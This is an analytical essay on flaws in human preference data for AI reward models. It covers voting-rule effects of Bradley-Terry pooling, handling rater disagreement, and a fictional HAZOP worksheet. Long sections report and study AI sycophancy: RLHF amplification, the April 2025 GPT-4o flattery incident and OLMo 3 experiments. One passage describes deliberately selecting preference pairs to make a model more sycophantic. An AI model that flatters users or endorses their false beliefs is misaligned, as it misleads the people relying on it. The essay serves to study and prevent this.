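Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and the model writes three. Toast A is full of risky jokes, B is warm with one joke, and C is solemn. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the toast in each row to the toast in each column:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
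| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Raters prefer toast A to B by 60 to 40, and to C by the same margin. But if a developer collects the same number of labels on each pair and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each toast, B gets the highest score. If A's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

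This happens because the formula has too few scores to match all three contests, so the best fit matches each toast's total across its contests instead. For A, it predicts 0.42 against B and 0.78 against C, which add up to the correct 1.2. A toast with a higher total therefore gets a higher score. Ranking candidates by such totals is a voting rule called the Borda count.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda count whenever something affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. This "hidden context" can be the rater's identity or mood, or the version of the instructions. The proof assumes unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models must generalise from limited data, which can make their rankings worse. *AI Alignment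 From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model restricted to a fixed set of features can score an answer below one that every rater liked less.

Small decisions about the data can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before training. In the example, this turns A's two 60–40 results into outright wins, so A comes first. The developer may think of this step as data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts the contests that each candidate wins. A also comes first if raters see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so B leads only because the data include C, a toast that everyone considers worse than B.

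Raters who understood this could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank the toasts A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters this incentive.

### Why neither winner is simply the mistake

Choosing B is not necessarily an error, even though most raters prefer A, because 40% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Which toast would satisfy raters more on average depends on how strongly they feel, which rankings do not record. Suppose the majority would give A 10 points and B 9, while the minority would give A 0 and B 10. A then averages 6 and B averages 9.4. The same rankings also fit a case where the majority would give A 10 and B 2, while the minority would give A 8 and B 10. A then averages 9.2 and B averages 5.2.

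Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information that could determine whether they can afford college. In that case the strong preferences of a minority deserve more weight, though Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be quite dangerous.

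### Keeping the disagreement, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to store every label with a rater identifier. Developers can see disagreement only if several people judge the same pair, which means paying for more labels. Identifiers also reduce raters' privacy.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether keeping all the labels makes a difference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts, with about three people per answer. They then trained models to be less toxic, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1:

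| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority vote | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The comparison favours keeping disagreement, but the unanimous set may have done poorly because it was small. Raters differed on about 85% of answers, which left only some 260 of the 1,761 in that set. Averaging the ratings produced one per answer, as did using only the first rater's, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preserving degrees of opinion rather than from keeping each rater's judgement separate.

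Storing individual labels does not help much if the reward model then pools them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers could identify pairs that raters disagreed on. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts achieved 0.46 and one trained on every label achieved 0.44, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer, which would be wide for toast A and narrow for toast B. Zhang and colleagues developed a model of this kind. It scored 0.62 on the same test, which is an improvement, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary model. Such a model would still miss many contested pairs.

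Siththaranjan and colleagues used predicted spreads to make a reward model more cautious. They worked with an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer to 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. One distributional model did so for 32% of the prompts when it ranked answers by the average of each distribution, but for 13% when it ranked them by a very low point instead. The second ranking was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. It gives great weight to whoever dislikes an answer most, which is why it would favour toast B. It is therefore a way of choosing between the two groups of raters, and needs a justification like any other.

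Some methods that model disagreement don't cover a split like the one over the toasts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models only variation that doesn't change how the two answers are ranked. It would cover two raters who both prefer B but differ on how bad A is.

Developers can also train separate models for different groups. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the same scale. But agreement within each demographic group was low (alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity), so a model for "women" or "conservatives" would still pool people who disagree. Each model also has less data to train on, and members of a group may share a vendor's working conditions as well as an outlook. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*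 (2026) avoids fixed groups by learning a few basic reward functions and combining them differently for each rater. This method requires labels that identify the rater, and the developer still needs a voting rule to reach a collective decision.

Identifying different kinds of rater also requires more data from each person. If everyone makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that raters are indifferent or that they form two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that requires rankings of at least three answers.

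### Choosing a voting rule openly

Every method of pooling amounts to a voting rule, so some researchers propose choosing the rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, covers such rules. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can respect both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority ranking, and this loss would put toast A first.

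Nash learning from human feedback trains the assistant to do as well as possible in pairwise contests against any alternative, without assigning each answer a single score. It would also choose A here. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the assistant gives each answer some of the time instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in an idealised setting, Nash learning has the best possible guarantee against a large loss of average satisfaction. But when a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the assistant would never give the minority's favourite.

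*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning models with preferences in proportion to how common they are in the population. For the toasts, this could mean writing A 60% of the time and B 40%. This variety is harmless in a wedding toast, but a user with a medical question is unlikely to want advice that depends on a random draw.

### Whether to leave out contested items

Many developers prefer to remove contested pairs before training, and there is evidence that this helps. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Perhaps the preferences about content cancelled out and left formatting as the most consistent signal. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better results from training on only the "robust" pairs in Anthropic's dataset than on the whole dataset. In *When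 Data is the Algorithm*, removing pairs whose labels conflicted with an independent reward model improved two language models on almost all benchmarks.

The benefit of filtering varies with the data. *WorldPM* (2025) used reward models to filter preferences from question-and-answer websites. Filtering raised the resulting model's score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 69.0 to 85.4 with Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 with Stack Exchange data.

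These gains don't answer the main objection, which is that a reward model that has learned common preferences will flag an unusual taste as readily as a misclick, and removing both will raise scores on a benchmark built on common preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts, which suggests a similar risk, though the finding is disputed. Users will also still ask about contested subjects such as disciplining pets, and if the assistant was trained only on uncontested pairs, its answers will depend on what it learned from other subjects.

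The case for filtering is stronger when developers test a finished assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed. They then examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a popular benchmark. For 21 of these, people could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should comply or refuse. The benchmark's AI judge always favoured the answer that complied, so an assistant that was consistently cautious would score lower. Removing such prompts from a general test of ability narrows what the test measures but does not change what the assistant has learned.

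For training data, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sensibly recommends that developers resolve disagreement that comes from lapses or unclear guidelines, and preserve it where raters must draw on their own beliefs. A single contested pair may involve both kinds of disagreement, so developers should investigate before removing anything and keep a copy of whatever they remove. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, and outsiders could study them only after Zhang and colleagues published the individual labels with the creators' support.

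### What guidewords add

A HAZOP team could find several of these problems by applying guidewords to the pooling step. Applying PART OF to the range of opinions raises the possibility that only some raters' views survive a majority vote. Applying OTHER THAN to the winning answer could lead the team to notice that B has replaced the toast most people prefer. Applying MORE to how often each pair appears might reveal that the sampling schedule affects the result.

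But the team can't use guidewords to decide whose view should count. Ranking B first is the deviation if the design intent is to follow the majority, but ranking A first is the deviation if the intent is to avoid answers that many people dislike. On Coyne's extension model, each group's preference matters only as a guide to the developer's own. There is also no neutral rule for deciding. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule can satisfy even a few basic fairness criteria at once.

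The most useful entry will often come from applying the guide word NO to the voting rule, since the developer may never have chosen one. Once the labels arrive without rater identifiers, or with only one comparison per person, the developer can no longer use several of the alternative rules.

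## Sycophancy: a fault followed from labels to model behaviour

Researchers have traced sycophancy further from preference labels into finished models than any other fault. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. One answer agrees, and another explains that it doesn't. If raters tend to pick the first answer, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement, and training an assistant with that reward model may then make it agree too readily. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

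### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues presented the first evidence from real preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that raters prefer an answer. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

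No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But raters also favoured truthful answers. An answer that endorses a user's false belief gains from matching the belief but loses from being untruthful, so the regression doesn't show that raters prefer such answers overall.

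Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly by asking crowdworkers, for each of 266 misconceptions, to choose between an answer that convincingly endorsed it and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no internet access, and the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score from a reward model. The workers had not written the prompts either, so many probably just couldn't tell which answer was true.

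The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This may be partly because it favours detail, as the bare corrections contained no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

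Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

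| Claims in the prompt | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement with users' valid factual claims more than agreement with their invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral claims, which is much more worrying. The grading model matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, but people may well dispute which moral claims are invalid.

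*ELEPHANT* (2025) suggests that raters reward some kinds of agreeableness and not others. In 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

A model could learn sycophancy even from faultless labels. If users are right in most of the prompts, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but do not train a model to test it. A HAZOP team that examined only the raters' choices would find no deviation. To find the fault, the team would have to apply the guide word PART OF to the prompts and notice that the user is mistaken in too few of them.

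### When biased labels produce a biased reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when a bias in the labels makes an assistant more sycophantic. The bias is measured on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair that the starting model might produce, the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer are calculated. The average of these log-odds is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If, in each mixed pair, 60% of raters would choose the agreeing answer, the statistic is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4.

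The mean reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, so with unlimited labels the gap equals the statistic. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model therefore scores agreeing answers about 0.4 points higher.

Real choices never fit the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a statistic of 0.4 guarantees a gap of at least 0.18. With a poor fit there is no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which the statistic is 0.32 but the gap is slightly negative.

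The percentage of mixed pairs that the agreeing answer wins is a simpler measure, but it can mislead because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the statistic is about −0.09, so they receive a slightly lower reward on average.

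### How training amplifies the bias

If every agreeing answer has the same lead in reward over every correcting one, the ideal result of further training is

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(strength × lead)

Optimisation strength is 1/β, so it increases as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief about muscle, and agreement earns 0.4 more reward. The odds of agreement start at 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds by e^0.4 to give 0.64, or 39% of answers. At strength 5, it multiplies them by e^2 to give 3.17, or 76% of answers. Raters with a 60–40 preference for agreement can therefore produce an assistant that agrees about three times out of four.

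| Starting share | Lead for agreement | Share at strength 1 | Share at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 39% | 76% |
| 30% | 0.24 | 35% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 30% | 0.4, minus a penalty of 0.4 | 30% | 30% |

The second row uses a lead of 0.24. About the largest effect in the regression by Sharma and colleagues raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which adds 0.24 to the log-odds. Their estimate covers agreement in general, so the lead for agreement with false beliefs could be smaller or larger. The third row describes a starting model that rarely accepts the false belief. Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident. The increase is small in percentage points, but at strength 5 the assistant gives the wrong answer seven times as often.

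Agreeing answers do not all earn the same reward. The general theorem therefore compares the average of e^(strength × reward) across agreeing answers with the same average across correcting answers, weighting each answer by how often the starting model produces it. Training raises agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average. When optimisation is weak, this depends only on the gap in mean reward, but when it is strong, the highest-scoring answers in each group can determine the result.

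This can reverse the effect. In the case with a few terrible agreeing answers, the mean gap is negative, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. At strength 1, however, agreement rises from 30% to about 37%. Training almost eliminates the terrible answers but makes the other agreeing answers more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would have predicted that agreement would fall.

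### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user applied pressure. Some users suggested a wrong answer, as in the muscle example, and others challenged a previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128. The supportive answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions.

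The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. An assistant was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results support the theory of amplification but provide little evidence about the raters. The same reward model measured the bias and selected the answers, so a match between the two was likely. Nobody checked whether the original labels favoured agreement on similar prompts. The different instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, and a reward model might give higher scores for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement itself. The reward models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were probably much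 smaller than those the leading companies use. One of the published example prompts does not involve a false belief, since it asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The theory is also idealised, since it assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give every answer its own score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops early or exploits quirks in the reward.

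Earlier results from a commercial assistant were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often. In a separate test, best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes and answers tailored to the user's beliefs. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training also contributed.

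Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when raters label answers to their own prompts. A person who believes that muscle turns into fat is likely to phrase a question that way and prefer the answer that confirms it. An independent rater is less likely to share the belief. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it. A developer could test it by having the prompt's writer and another person label the same mixed pairs. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky source of labels, because the person who clicks has nearly always written the prompt.

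### Penalising agreement

If a reward model gives 0.4 too many points for agreement, the obvious remedy is to subtract 0.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the corrections that prevent training from increasing agreement with a false belief, a penalty of this kind keeps the assistant closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the worked example, the penalty returns the share of agreeing answers to 30% but no lower, because it removes only the increase due to training.

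In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to score each answer for sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. To test the penalty, they had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When the original reward model chose the best of up to 32 comments, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, they followed it less closely. The experiment did not measure whether the penalty made the comments worse in other ways.

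Such a penalty works only as well as its detector, because training might teach an assistant to endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses, such as hinting at agreement or leaving out the correction. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong. Otherwise it would discourage the assistant from confirming correct beliefs, such as that two plus two is four. A developer could have a program check factual beliefs against a reference answer, but there may be no such answer when a user describes a quarrel with a friend.

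Another option, suggested by Shapira and colleagues, is to replace human labels with AI judgements to avoid inheriting raters' biases. However, an AI judge can acquire a similar bias from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views.

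They then trained copies of a small model, each with a rubric that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite. The models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they expected them to encourage agreement. When they picked another 20 at random, emphasising the value raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

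### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

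OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), was more detailed and described the update as a combination of several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

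An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.3 points lower than a correction, while the signal from clicks scores it 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have 10%, agreement scores 0.22 points lower overall and training reduces it. If the weights change to 60% and 40% but the signals stay the same, agreement scores 0.02 points higher and training increases it.

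OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The clicks, which came from a self-selected group of users, probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this is unproven because neither account reports an experiment in which the company removed one change at a time.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks before release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
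| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good | The tests were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures included clicks and preferences, which can themselves favour agreement |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |
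| Safety tests | No blocking problem mentioned | They focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users |
| A specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed | – |

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new training signal. If people click thumbs-up when the model agrees with them, a more sycophantic model will do well both in training and in the trial. The expert testers had a more independent view, but they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against favourable numbers, and it later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

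Afterwards, OpenAI promised that problems of behaviour or personality could block a release even when metrics looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Most of these safeguards act on the finished model. The main change to the data, described in OpenAI's first account, is a plan to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

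### What a guideword would have added

A HAZOP team could have started from the intent that a thumbs-up records the quality of an answer. Applying the guide word AS WELL AS to this intent gives "the click records quality and also agreement with the user". This is weak evidence that the method would have found the fault in advance, because the deviation is easy to identify once the failure is well known.

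OpenAI had thought of sycophancy without needing a guideword. Sharma and colleagues had published their results in 2023, OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged the behaviour, and its staff had discussed the risk for GPT-4o. But the company's release process had no test for it. A HAZOP worksheet might have helped, because each row has a space for existing safeguards. A blank space beside "agreement" would at least have given the team a reason to assign someone to build a test. A checklist that included "sycophancy" could have done the same.

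AS WELL AS is less helpful when nobody has named the fault yet. Besides quality, the label might record length, warmth, confidence, humour or the rater's mood, and the team can't tell from the guideword which of these matter. A regression like the one by Sharma and colleagues could supply that information, since each of its 23 features is something the label might record as well as quality, and the fitted effects show which ones predict the raters' choices. Guidewords and statistics would work well together here, provided that somebody includes agreement in the list of features.

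The team would also have to look at the prompts because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, sycophancy is a relation between an answer and the belief the user expressed. A program can count the emojis in an answer without seeing the prompt, but "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data contains no visible preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before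 preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. No human labelled the pairs. In about half of them, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The developers assumed the larger model's answer would be better. But when challenged, the larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer.

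Blank and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in the data and found almost none. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact. None of those 11 showed the model giving in to a mistaken user. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. By this last measure, the labels appear to discourage sycophancy.

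The sycophancy seems to come from many small differences in how the two models write. DPO makes the trained model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, including in ways that don't appear in any single answer. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels.

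Fifteen models were then trained on answers from different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so some of this relationship may reflect differences in size or ability rather than in sycophancy. The experiments covered only one kind of sycophancy, and all the trained models had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

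The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely each resembled the change in the model's internal activity, but discarding up to 60,000 of the most similar pairs left the trained model just as sycophantic. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could randomly discard more than 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy.

Someone could also make a model more sycophantic by deliberately selecting the preference pairs it is trained on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in an existing preference dataset. A model scored each pair by how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic increased its preference for the chosen answer. Training on the selected pairs made other models more sycophantic than training on a random selection. Earlier work had found that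 pairs selected this way look unrelated to the trait they were selected for.

A reviewer who reads pairs one at a time could not be expected to find such a fault. A HAZOP team could in principle catch it by applying AS WELL AS to the source of the answers, which gives "the label separates good answers from bad and also one model from another", but someone would first have to list the source as a property to examine. The same fault could arise with human raters if they usually prefer the answers of a more capable model that is also more sycophantic. This is an inference, because Blank and colleagues did not study human labels. They did find that sycophancy rose less when an AI judge chose between answers from a varied pool of models, which gives the inference some support.

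Another study of OLMo 3 reached a different conclusion about preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested OLMo 3 and two other open models after each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy seemed to come from earlier stages, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

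For OLMo 3, the score on the benchmark most like the test by Blank and colleagues rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. That benchmark used maths and medical questions and more elaborate objections, some with citations. How much preference training appears to contribute to sycophancy therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure sycophancy. Both studies found, however, that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy in another model, Tülu 3.

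Neither study rules out human labels as a source of sycophancy. The preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came mostly from AI models and AI judges. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had undergone preference training. Sycophancy that began with human raters could have reached the open models this way, but nobody outside the companies can check.

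The context in which people use an assistant also affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a short user profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant could therefore be sycophantic even if its developer had removed every bias from the labels.

To address the fault in OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues recommend taking the preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. This requires developers to test the source models before collecting any pairs.

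## A worked guideword analysis of a small preference dataset

Researchers could trace sycophancy from labels into models because somebody had already named it. A HAZOP team starts with a design and has to find the faults itself. The example here and its figures are fictional, so they can illustrate the method but can't show how well it works.

Suppose a small company is building an assistant that answers household questions about bills, repairs and minor ailments. It plans to collect 20,000 comparisons and train one reward model on them. One hundred contract raters will provide 18,000 of the comparisons. Three of them will compare the answers in each of 6,000 pairs and mark the better one as "slightly" or "much" better. Users of a trial version will provide the other 2,000, one vote per pair, when the app shows them two answers to their own question.

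### Six nodes and 48 cells

The team divides the pipeline into six nodes and writes one sentence of design intent for each:

| Node | Design intent |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The guide tells raters how to choose the answer that would help the asker more |
| Prompts | The prompts resemble the questions that users will ask |
| Answer pairs | Each pair shows two complete answers to one prompt, one more helpful than the other |
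| Raters | The people who compare the answers can judge which would help the asker more |
| Labelling | The rater reads both answers, applies the guide and records the better one |
| Pooling | Each judgement has the weight that the company intends and stays linked to its rater, date and version of the guide |

Before using any guidewords, the team finds that the intent for labelling doesn't describe users, because they will vote without seeing the guide. The team adds to the intent that a user's vote should record which answer the user found more helpful.

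It then crosses the six nodes with eight guidewords, the usual seven plus LATE, because the guide, the raters and the models may all change during the project. A full HAZOP would examine several properties of each node. This team treats each node as a whole, which keeps the grid to 48 cells but means that one cell can contain several deviations. The grid shows the first one that the team thought of:

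| | Instructions | Prompts | Answer pairs | Raters | Labelling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No rule for conflicts between criteria | No prompts reach the raters | The two answers are identical | Nobody who sees the pair can judge it | The rater has no preference but must choose | Nobody has chosen a voting rule |
| MORE | The guide is too long to remember | One question appears hundreds of times | The answers are too long to read carefully | A few raters give most of the labels | Raters compare more pairs an hour than they can read | User votes have more weight than planned |
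| LESS | The guide is too vague to apply | Too few users in the prompts are mistaken | The answers are too alike to compare | There are fewer independent opinions than raters | Raters check fewer facts than the guide requires | The file omits how strong each preference was |
| AS WELL AS | The examples also teach a house style | The prompts also contain personal details | The answers differ in source as well as helpfulness | Raters' friends help with the work | The label records length as well as helpfulness | Test pairs end up in the training data |
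| PART OF | The guide covers only some subjects | Only some kinds of question appear | Raters see answers without their links | Only some groups of people take part | The rater reads only the opening lines | Only unanimous pairs remain |
| REVERSE | The guide rewards what it should discourage | – | The screen swaps the labels A and B | A rater wants the worse answer to win | The rater clicks on the worse answer | The file lists the rejected answer as the winner |
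| OTHER THAN | Raters use an old version of the guide | Staff invent the prompts | The answers belong to a different prompt | A chatbot chooses in place of the rater | The rater judges tone instead of accuracy | The company trains on the wrong file |
| LATE | The guide changes after labelling begins | The prompts predate a change in the law | The answers come from an outdated model | Medical reviewers join after the medical prompts are finished | Tired raters choose differently at the end of a shift | The last batch misses the training run |

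The dash marks the one combination the team skipped as meaningless, because a question has no opposite that someone could send to the raters by mistake.

### Ten rows of the worksheet

To the usual worksheet entries, the team adds a check and the result that would count as a failure. These are ten of the rows:

| Cell | Deviation | Cause | Consequence for the trained model | Existing safeguard | Check |
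|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, NO | No rule says whether accuracy or tone comes first | The guide's authors wrote about each criterion separately | Its warnings are sometimes too gentle to notice | Raters can email questions | Ask 20 raters which comes first; fails if fewer than 16 agree |
| Prompts, NO | No prompts reach the raters | An export fails | None, because labelling stops | Raters complain at once | None needed |
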